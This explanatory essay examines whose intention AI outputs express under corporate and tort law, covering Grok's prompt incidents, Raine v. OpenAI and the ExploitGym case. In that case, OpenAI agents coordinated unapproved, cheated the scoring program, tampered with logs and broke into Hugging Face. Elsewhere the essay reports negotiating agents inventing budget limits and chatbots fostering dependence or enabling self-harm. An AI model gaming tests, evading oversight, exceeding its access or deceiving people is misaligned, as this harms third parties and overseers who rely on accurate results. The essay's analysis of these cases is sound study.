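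A supplier can nevertheless express an intention through a model it no longer controls. If DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for Tibetans, the flaws would express DeepSeek's intention on every computer that ran the model. DeepSeek's own system for building models would be enough to identify that intention, without treating DeepSeek and its users as a network. The supplier's lack of control matters when users later change the model. If a user fine-tunes R1 to insult customers, that behaviour expresses the user's intention, not DeepSeek's.

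The company that deploys a model does control its own product, and could be at fault for what it chose not to find out. Bant discusses a retailer that sells suspiciously cheap clothes from a country known for forced labour. If the retailer never investigates its suppliers, she sees this as a conscious choice, not just an oversight. A firm that had read CrowdStrike's findings and then used R1, untested, to write software for a Uyghur charity would be in a similar position. It would be reckless about the flaws but wouldn't intend them. Before the findings came out, the same firm might not even have been careless. Bant presumes that a company knows the features its system needs in order to work, and a hidden reaction to the word "Uyghur" is not one of them.

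### How the law divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids these questions by assigning duties to companies based on what they did. Article 25, as adopted in 2024, concerns high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system or substantially modifies it. It also takes them over if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants. The original provider no longer has those duties for the new system, but must cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

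Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts components that suppliers offer to the public under free and open-source licences, but not general-purpose models, the broad kind behind most chatbots. It is hard to see how a supplier could make such an agreement with everyone who downloads its model. Parliament and the EU's member governments amended the Act in July 2026. The changes include obligations to cooperate along the supply chain, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also postpone the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

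Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify another company's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, such a company becomes the provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original amount uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) and 10²³ for others.

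The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original model learned from 3 trillion tokens, a company that adjusted all its weights would have to train it on more than 1 trillion further tokens to pass the limit, which very few will do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and says that a company which does pass the limit only has to document its own changes and new training data.

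Limiting the duty in this way fits the causal path well, since each company answers for its own choices. The one-third threshold fits much less well, because a small amount of training can change behaviour drastically, as it did in the insecure-code experiments. A company that deliberately made a model hostile this way would stay far below the threshold, even though the hostility would express the company's intention and not the original developer's.

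The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later. Such requests could uncover evidence of what a supplier wanted from its training. But providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities or giving it to companies that build on their models. They must still publish a summary of their training data, but the summary would seldom reveal why they chose that data.

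A US lawsuit against Google tested whether the supplier of an AI component could be liable for a death. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed conversational AI at Google before starting the company. Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component maker and had knowingly helped the company sell a dangerous product. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app.

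In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including both of these claims against Google. A component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's part in the integration. She had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so she did not find that Google had done anything wrong. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and no court decided the claims.

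Neither claim required Garcia to prove that Google wanted the chatbots to harm her son. The component claim depended on what Google had contributed to the product, and the claim about helping depended on what Google knew. A similar claim against Alibaba over Airbnb's assistant would be harder to make, because publishing weights for anyone to download involves a company far less in a customer's product than helping to integrate them does. Alibaba could still be liable if its model was defective when released.

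## Deployment: system prompts, safeguards and the decision to release

Airbnb decides what instructions its assistant gets, who can use it and whether it stays online, although it can't change how Alibaba trained its Qwen models. Every company that offers a model to the public makes choices like these, and they are often the easiest place to find an intention. They come after tests have shown how the model behaves, and they are few compared with the billions of documents and scores that go into training. Somebody makes each one on a particular day, often in plain English. The company can reverse most of them quickly, so leaving one in place is also a choice.

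### Grok's instructions

A system prompt is about the most direct way a developer can tell a model what to do. Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain publicly what had gone wrong with the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and values. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. xAI restored the earlier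 prompt and posted its system prompts online. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

If this account is right, somebody wanted Grok to give a certain answer about South Africa and wrote an instruction that made it do so. That answer satisfies both content match and causal path. The person probably didn't want Grok to raise the subject in unrelated conversations, because that exposed the edit.

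It is less clear that the intention was also xAI's. Under *Tesco*, an ordinary employee who evades a review does not act as the company. But xAI did not say how senior the person was, and "unauthorised" means less if the person who skipped the review was in charge of it. Section 250 would not attribute the edit to xAI even if a senior manager had made it, because it covers only offences, and a chatbot's political opinion usually isn't one. The American rule applies whatever the person's rank, but it requires an intent to benefit the company, which someone using Grok to spread a personal opinion may not have had. Under the organisational culture approach, the weak review counts against xAI, but the company's reversal of the edit suggests that it had not adopted the opinion. On the published facts, Grok's answers expressed one person's intention, and nothing shows that it was also the company's.

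The July case is less clear-cut. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised but blamed a different change. It said that an update to other code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had made Grok "deviate from its intended behavior", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was active for 16 hours and brought outdated instructions back into use. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the instructions led it to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. In a passage reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok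 AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI stated that its intent was for Grok to be helpful and truthful, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

Whoever wrote the outdated instructions presumably once wanted a blunt Grok that matched the mood of a conversation. If xAI had since dropped that idea, and the person who made the update didn't know it would restore the old text, then nobody still intended the model to receive those instructions. xAI can less easily say it didn't intend the instruction from the holiday weekend, because it had adopted that one only days earlier. But neither text contained an instruction to praise Hitler. People who tell a chatbot to be politically incorrect intend it to offend somebody, and they risk it going further than they want. xAI had reason to take that risk seriously after what had happened in May, which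 is an argument that it was reckless rather than that it intended the result.

xAI was also only partly right to call the problem independent of the language model. The update may have triggered the posts, but a model's training affects how it interprets an instruction to be blunt, and many models would merely have become rude. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. xAI could test this by giving the same instructions to a different model.

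xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so Grok's instructions failed three times in under six months. Bant's argument about the cook who keeps serving pancakes works only if the same thing keeps happening. Here the recurring problem was poor control over a text that affects every reply. After February xAI knew that someone could change the prompt without permission, so if it did little about this before May, it was careless and perhaps reckless. That doesn't show that it wanted any of the resulting posts. The case would be stronger if the faulty instructions always favoured the same political views and xAI reversed them only when the public noticed. To find out, an investigator would also need to see the bad edits that xAI caught in time.

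### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August and amended their complaint in October. No court has made findings on their allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* about what OpenAI did, knew and wanted.

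The Raines' main allegation is that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users talking. Its 2022 guidelines listed self-harm as content that ChatGPT should refuse to produce. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its first Model Spec, which told the assistant to give people "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood", to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines say that in February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

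The Raines quote OpenAI's own documents, so the argument is mostly about why OpenAI changed its rule. The text they quote from the 2022 rule, which they read as a ban on any discussion of suicide, covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A user who confides that he is in despair isn't asking for that, so the 2024 rule might have filled a gap. OpenAI could also have worried that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. The Raines cite an open letter from September 2025, in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell suicidal users it isn't human and refer them to people who can help. The letter is good evidence about what OpenAI should do, but it came too late to show what OpenAI was thinking in 2024. Drafts and internal messages could show whether staff were discussing clinical advice or time spent in the app.

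OpenAI's written rules match only part of the alleged behaviour. ChatGPT kept talking to Adam, as the rules required. It also allegedly validated his plans and gave him practical information, although the February 2025 rules said that it "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The documents are therefore evidence that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to keep suicidal users in conversation, but not that OpenAI intended it to help them harm themselves. They also don't prove that the rules caused ChatGPT to keep talking to Adam. The Raines describe the Model Spec as programming, but OpenAI applies it mainly through training, so the Raines would need evidence that the training or the system prompt changed to follow the new text.

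The Raines' best link between the two kinds of behaviour is OpenAI's statement, on the day they sued, that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. They also cite results OpenAI published with GPT-5 that August. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5 per cent in tests that used whole conversations. Test conversations can be harder than ordinary ones, and a chat service may have other safeguards. Still, anyone who saw the second score and kept offering GPT-4o to millions of people could be virtually certain that it would sometimes give such instructions. That would be oblique intention under a broad description of the behaviour, even if nobody had a particular user in mind. It therefore matters a great deal when OpenAI learned of the weakness. Adam died four months before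 it published the score, and the complaint leaves open whether it learned of the weakness before or after launch.

OpenAI's automated systems had also flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but the Raines say that no safeguard ever ended a conversation. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to print copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The comparison suggests that OpenAI could have intervened, although ending a conversation risks abandoning someone in distress and refusing to print lyrics doesn't. It is harder to say that OpenAI knew about Adam. If no employee read the flags, there is no human knowledge to aggregate. OpenAI would probably score high on Perrier's measure, since the information was easy to retrieve, but without a completed check that amounts only to constructive knowledge. Under the organisational culture approach,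 the answer depends on what the flags were for. If a company measures danger accurately and never acts on the result, it may have decided to tolerate the danger, or it may have built the system for some other purpose, such as research.

The allegation about the release date makes it unusually easy to identify whose intention was involved, because it concerns one decision by a named chief executive. According to the Raines, Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for safety tests. They say, citing press reports, that this cut months of planned testing to a week. If they prove this, they will have shown that Altman intended to launch before Google and accepted the risk of what further tests might have found, but not that he knew what those tests would have found, because cutting tests short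 leaves the people in charge knowing less. An executive who saw only the model's perfect score on single-message tests would have had some reason to think it safe. It would be different if somebody had chosen that kind of test to avoid a worse result.

OpenAI also chose whom to serve. The Raines allege that it marketed ChatGPT for homework and did not verify ages, and they quote Altman acknowledging that teenagers use it "as a therapist, a life coach". A company that knows this can't treat a distressed teenager as an unforeseeable user. But knowing about this use is different from seeking it, which a company would do by advertising its chatbot to lonely teenagers as a friend.

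The family's lawyers told Ostrovsky (2025) of *TIME* that the October amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. But the complaint's main claims are still defective design, failure to warn and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes these as familiar doctrines in a new setting, and none of them requires an intention to harm. To support punitive damages, the Raines allege "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, which is closer to recklessness. The intentional act they allege is the removal of the safeguards. Their case resembles *Productivity Partners* in this respect, although the college in that case already knew what its safeguards were preventing.

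OpenAI declined to discuss the details of the amended complaint and said that it continually refines its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against the company and paused them until they had a trial judge, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would take it outside product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families on 1 December as still learning whether they can hold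 the company legally responsible. The parties in *Garcia* settled before that question was resolved.

### Leaving a model running

A company learns more about its model after release, so the same inaction can mean different things at different times. Suppose a company releases an assistant on day 0. On day 10 its safety researchers establish that the assistant encourages dependence by telling lonely users that it understands them better than their friends do. They file a report that no senior manager reads. On day 30 the growth team finds that these users chat far more than others, and the head of product receives a chart of this finding and the researchers' report. At a review on day 90, she leaves the assistant unchanged.

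| | Identification | Aggregation | Organisational culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 10 | Ignorance | Ignorance | Ignorance |
| Day 10 | Ignorance | Knowledge | Knowledge, if the researchers' job is to monitor models for the company |
| Day 30 | Knowledge, then recklessness about harm if she does nothing | Knowledge of the behaviour and its commercial value | Knowledge, but too early to infer an intention |
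| Day 90 | Oblique intention, or direct intention if she wants the dependence | Still only knowledge | Intention, if leaving it unchanged fits how the company normally works |

Ignorance before day 10 may still be negligent if other developers test for dependence and this one doesn't.

Under identification, nothing changes until day 30, because the researchers aren't senior enough to count. The head of product then knows what the assistant does, but she hasn't yet decided to let it continue, since she needs time to check the report and have someone prepare a remedy. If a remedy is ready on day 45 and she turns it down, her intention dates from that day, and the review on day 90 only confirms it. She is virtually certain that the assistant will go on encouraging dependence, so she obliquely intends that. She may be only reckless about the consequences, such as a user who stops seeing his doctor,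 because she knows that this could happen but not that it will.

Her reason for leaving the dependence alone determines whether she also directly intends it. If she would have approved the remedy had usage stayed flat, she is keeping the dependence as a means to higher usage, and people directly intend the means they choose. If she rejects the remedy because it would also make the assistant cold towards the bereaved, she would rather be rid of the dependence and still intends it only obliquely.

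Aggregating what employees knew gives the earliest date for the company's knowledge. A court might accept aggregation more readily here than in *Kojic*, because the researchers' job was to report problems. The growth team's chart on day 30 adds a motive, but having a fact in one department's files and a motive in another's does not mean the company made a decision.

The organisational culture approach needs time, because one unread report may be an accident. By day 90 an investigator can examine how the company usually handles such reports. If every review begins with usage figures and none has ever considered a safety report, the outcome was normal for the company's procedure. If the company usually fixes such problems within a month, this case looks more like one manager's choice.

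The assistant might give the same reply on day 5 and day 95, using the same weights, but the reply expresses nobody's intention on day 5 and the head of product's intention on day 95. Her intention did not shape the reply, but it helped cause it by keeping the assistant in service. If she had withdrawn the assistant, the reply would not have appeared. The company's own servers also produce every reply, so she is more than a bystander. A developer that has published its weights can't stop other people from running them, so its inaction after a complaint shows much less about its intentions.

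State governments now make a similar argument against OpenAI. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued it, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safer than they are. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states rely partly on warnings from whistleblowers, and that they treat some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI directly intended to build dependence. When several states subpoenaed the company in June, it replied that it already had measures to protect users and took the states' concerns seriously, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026).

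OpenAI's record after complaints is mixed. It withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o within days. According to Fortune (2025), it said in August 2025 that GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing flattery and avoiding emotional reliance, and it promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. A company that put users' dependence above everything else would not have taken these steps. But the Raines complain that GPT-4o was still available in October 2025, with no restrictions for minors. That month Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, "not because we are usage-maxxing". OpenAI's internal forecasts would be better evidence of its reasons than either side's account.

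### When the deployer did not build the model

xAI and OpenAI trained the models they deployed. Suppose instead that a tutoring firm licenses a general model and writes in the system prompt that no pupil should leave without booking another lesson. The assistant then pesters a tired child for ten minutes. This expresses the tutoring firm's intention. The developer wanted a model that follows deployers' instructions, but it didn't know about this one, and a general wish for obedience doesn't cover everything that deployers ask for. If the developer learns of the prompt and keeps supplying the model, it can be virtually certain that the pestering will continue, and its position becomes much like that of the head of product.

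Identification is easy here if the firm is small and its owner wrote the prompt herself.

The case is harder when a deployer's prompt doesn't mention a behaviour. If the model flatters pupils by default and the firm's prompt doesn't mention flattery, the flattery doesn't at first express any intention of the firm's. But parents will complain to the firm, and the developer may never see their complaints, so the firm can reach its own day 10 before the developer knows about the flattery. The firm can't retrain the model, and changing to another may take months, as DoorDash told the House committees. But it can add a sentence to the prompt in minutes, so a firm that hasn't tried this after three months has little excuse. If it has tried and the model still flatters, keeping the model may still amount to oblique intention, but the attempt is good evidence that the firm doesn't want the flattery.

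### What the user wanted

Sometimes the purpose behind a reply is the user's. The day after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If a user asks for praise of Hitler and gets it, the reply expresses the user's intention, which directly produced it. But Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, and no user's purpose explains those. An investigator therefore has to examine each reply separately. Even where users did ask, the company chose how compliant to make its chatbot and may have been reckless about what users would request.

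A user's purposes can also conflict. Some of ChatGPT's replies in *Raine* answered Adam's questions, but his parents quote a message in which he wrote that he wanted someone to stop him. OpenAI's rules forbade ChatGPT from enabling self-harm even if a user asked. His questions therefore help explain why the subject came up, but not why the safeguards failed.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, fearing that he would use it again to plan threats and violence against her. Her first claim in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which applies when a person supplies something dangerous to someone they should know is likely to misuse it, such as by lending a car to a drunk friend. Under this claim, the harmful purpose is the user's, and OpenAI is at fault for continuing to supply him with ChatGPT.

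OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first heard about the situation. The woman's lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If OpenAI had earlier notice and knew what he was using ChatGPT for, leaving the account open was at least reckless. Any threats he planned would still express his intention. OpenAI would share that intention only if someone there wanted ChatGPT to help him or was virtually certain that it would.

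## When no team intended the behaviour

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools. During the test, called ExploitGym, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As far as anyone has shown, nobody wanted this to happen, whereas at least one person wants the result when somebody uses a chatbot to plan threats.

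METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with help from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. Over seven days, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a message board nobody had approved. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

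According to The Decoder's coverage at the time, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence for this conclusion but doesn't prove it, since noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. METR had already urged AI companies to investigate how such motives arise from training and deployment, which an investigator would also need to know to trace the causes of the behaviour in detail.

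The causal path is broadly clear, because OpenAI trained the agents, set the task and built the isolated environments. But the agents' behaviour doesn't match what OpenAI's staff intended, which was for them to exploit software weaknesses only in the test's own targets. Cheating the scoring program also spoils the measurement the staff were trying to make, which is strong evidence that they didn't intend it.

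California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. These allegations are about risk and could be true even if everyone at OpenAI was appalled by the break-in.

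The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also called it one of "80 known incidents". If OpenAI knew before July about many similar incidents involving its own agents, somebody there may have been virtually certain that some agents would escape from some test. The number alone doesn't show when the incidents happened or what OpenAI knew about them. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it.

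If California can't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the danger, a court won't find a guilty individual through identification and will have little knowledge to combine through aggregation. The company's systems would suggest that it wanted accurate test results but was careless about getting them. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to handle such cases.

### The model as part of the company's mind

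*Respondeat superior* requires a guilty employee, so a company may escape liability when an algorithm does the harm. In an Oxford Law Blogs summary of his work (2019), Diamantis warns that this gives companies a reason to automate before the technology is safe.

Diamantis (2020) proposes a solution in *The Extended Corporate Mind* based on the extended mind thesis, a philosophical theory that a mind includes anything that helps enough with thinking. A person's mind might then include a calculator or a card index of contacts. By the same reasoning, a company could "know" information on its servers and "intend" the decisions of its automated systems.

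He thinks courts should treat a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as having the same state of mind as one whose employees behaved the same way. Suppose a bank's software repeatedly trades on confidential information. If a court would infer intention from the same pattern of trades by human traders, it should also infer it from the software's trades. The best argument for this is that a company should not escape liability by replacing its traders with software.

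The comparison with a calculator is convincing when a company relies on what its software produces, as the bank does when it keeps the profits. OpenAI did not rely on the attack on Hugging Face for anything. Its agents were also working against the purpose of the test and trying to alter the records of it, so it would be strange to treat them as part of OpenAI's mind in the way a calculator might be part of its owner's.

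Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and if these were on OpenAI's servers, Diamantis's theory could imply that the company knew what the agents were planning. Perrier's *Operationalising Extended Cognition* works better here because it requires a completed check, and unread messages show only what OpenAI could have discovered.

Diamantis (2022) proposes a simpler test in *Employed Algorithms*. A company that has substantial control over an algorithm and benefits substantially from it should be liable for the algorithm's wrongs as if the algorithm were a human employee. The break-in might still not be OpenAI's crime, because the American rule requires that the employee meant to benefit the company. A human tester who broke into another firm to find out how his own work would be marked would probably be acting for himself.

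### Conduct that courts treat as intentional

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been only a matter of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose, such as enforcing a contract, without deciding whether the system has a mind. The people and companies behind the system remain answerable for what it does.

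Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts usually take as signs of intention. In the first, they told an agent to build a small web server with a login system, then introduced obstacles such as missing software and corrupted settings. They did this 50 times, varying the order and severity of the obstacles. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it finished the task most often when it faced all four kinds of obstacle at once. They think this was because small fixes were then useless and the agent had to change its whole approach, for example by using another programming language.

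In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One agent's instructions were to keep the cost low and obtain the source code, and the other's were to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template contract or advice on tactics. They always reached agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted exchanges, and their contracts included terms nobody had suggested. They also regularly misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits, although their instructions had not mentioned deception.

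Gervais and Nay acknowledge that these were controlled tests of a few abilities. They did not compare the agents with people or simpler software, so it is hard to say how distinctive the behaviour was. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human guidance. Readers therefore have to rely partly on one AI system's judgement of whether others acted purposefully.

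The negotiation results are most useful as evidence of what people could foresee. A company that has seen agents lie to get a better price can't easily claim to be surprised when its own agent does the same. If it uses such an agent without safeguards, it may be reckless. Gervais and Nay draw a similar conclusion for criminal law, where they oppose attributing intent to the AI system itself.

For other areas of law, they propose that courts consider five factors. The table applies them to the Hugging Face agents.

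| Factor | What supports treating conduct as intentional | The Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own means | Strong support, since they organised the attack themselves |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps going | Strong support, since they continued for days |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Little support, since Hugging Face was not relying on them |
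| Opacity | Nobody can properly explain what it did | Limited support, since investigators could reconstruct much of it |
| Deployment context | The setting is risky or the users are vulnerable | Strong support, since the test involved hacking |

Only the first two factors have much to do with whether the conduct was purposeful. Opacity may be a good reason to make a company explain its system or pay for the harm, but it is not evidence that the system was aiming at the result. If opacity counted towards intent, a court could use the label "intentional" to decide who should pay, but not to identify whose intention the behaviour expressed.

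This does little harm in contract law, which already binds people to promises they did not mean. It is more troubling in fraud cases, where a company could be found to have intended a lie that none of its staff told, wanted or expected.

Another objection is that treating a system's conduct as intentional effectively makes the system a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that a finding for one legal purpose would not apply to others, that the system would gain no rights, and that a human or company would still be responsible. Their reply answers the worry about personhood well, but it doesn't solve the problem with fraud.

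### The model's goals as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang also examine what an AI system seems to be aiming at, but they do so to find out which people were at fault. They look for three kinds of evidence. The system's goals, as shown by its reward function or fine-tuning data, help to establish what its makers intended. Its predictions, such as a warning in its logs, help to establish what the makers could have foreseen. Its safeguards show how much care the makers took.

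Mukherjee and Chang draw a graph with a point for each person, company or AI system and arrows for their influence on one another. Each arrow has a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, for how much that influence matters in deciding fault. An AI system can't be liable, so they trace the arrows back through it to the people who shaped or used it.

In their main example, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report, and it launches agents called ScraperBots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer had rewarded CreatorBot mainly for collecting and combining data quickly. The developer's internal tests had shown that it kept identifying illegal copying as the most efficient method, and CreatorBot's logs contained warnings of probable infringement. The only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although a filter that recognised copyright notices was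 feasible.

Mukherjee and Chang compare two users of CreatorBot. One innocently asks it for a report on market trends in renewable energy. The other knows how aggressively it collects data and tells it to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research.

| Arrow | Innocent user | User who wants restricted data |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to CreatorBot | Heavy | Heavy |
| User to CreatorBot | Light | Heavy |
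| CreatorBot to ScraperBots | No fault of its own | No fault of its own |

The innocent user bears little blame, especially if CreatorBot never revealed that it had launched other agents. The user who wants restricted data bears much more, but the developer may share the blame for building something so easy to misuse. If a fine-tuner had weakened the safeguards or a deployer had turned off the warnings, the graph would need another arrow from that company.

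This method's main advantage is that it directs a court to records that developers often have and separates the contributions of several companies. But most of what it finds is carelessness. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to an accident in October 2023, when a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging the victim about 20 feet. The heavy arrow runs from Cruise to its software because the design was faulty, whether or not anyone at Cruise wanted this to happen.

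Even the evidence about goals is less direct than *Operational Agency* suggests. The paper describes a system's goal-directedness as "the encoded, operational will of its human creators". That is a fair description of a reward function, which people write, but often not of the habits a model learns from the reward. OpenAI's staff rewarded nerdy language and got a model that talked about goblins, and researchers who trained models on insecure code got models that praised tyrants. A court should therefore examine what the staff wrote and what they said about it, and be slow to infer their intentions from the model's behaviour.

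The weights are also matters of judgement, so two experts could draw the same graph and assign different weights. Mukherjee and Chang accept this and leave the decision to the judge or jury, who would have the documents and expert testimony.

If no reasonable developer could have predicted a behaviour and poor safeguards did not make it possible, nobody is at fault under the method. Mukherjee and Chang see this as a necessary protection for careful developers. They also expect difficulties when thousands of agents from different companies influence one another, because nobody may be able to trace the result to any one person's choices. At Hugging Face the agents influenced one another, but they were all OpenAI's. A graph would have arrows from the staff who trained the agents, from the staff who set up the test, and between the agents themselves. The arrows between agents might show how the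 cheating spread, but they would not add anyone to those at fault.

Criminal law has long had a rule for people who act through somebody innocent, such as an adult who gets a small child to steal. The adult is guilty as if he had stolen the goods himself. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system is an ideal example of such an "innocent agent". The rule would cover a manager who deliberately sent agents to attack Hugging Face, but it doesn't help when no guilty person is behind them.

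### Judging companies by reasonable care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as resembling agents that have no intentions but can put people at risk. They would mostly judge the companies and people who design and use these programs by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk, rather than by anyone's intentions.

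Ayres and Balkin's best argument is based on why the law requires a guilty state of mind. In defamation, the actual malice rule keeps fear of lawsuits from stopping people discussing public affairs. A program can't be frightened, so it doesn't need this protection. Ayres and Balkin therefore compare a chatbot that invents an accusation to a defective product, and would ask whether its maker had taken reasonable steps to prevent such errors. Someone like Mark Walters could still lose under this test, since the Georgia court found that he had not shown negligence either.

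*Operational Agency* uses a well-known formula for reasonable care, from an opinion by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost or burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that isolating agents properly during a test would cost $200,000 and prevent a break-in that would do $10 million of damage. At a 5 per cent probability of a break-in, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer should pay for the isolation. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000 and leaving out the isolation is not negligent.

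There may be no good estimate of P for a new kind of behaviour. Previous incidents would help, which is partly why the timing of Bonta's 80 incidents matters. OpenAI's statement that every major lab faces the same problem may also help California more than OpenAI, because a widely known problem is easier to foresee. If OpenAI meant that its precautions were normal for the industry, it would face another of Hand's decisions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugboats without radios to receive storm warnings. Hand held that common practice was not always good enough, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device.

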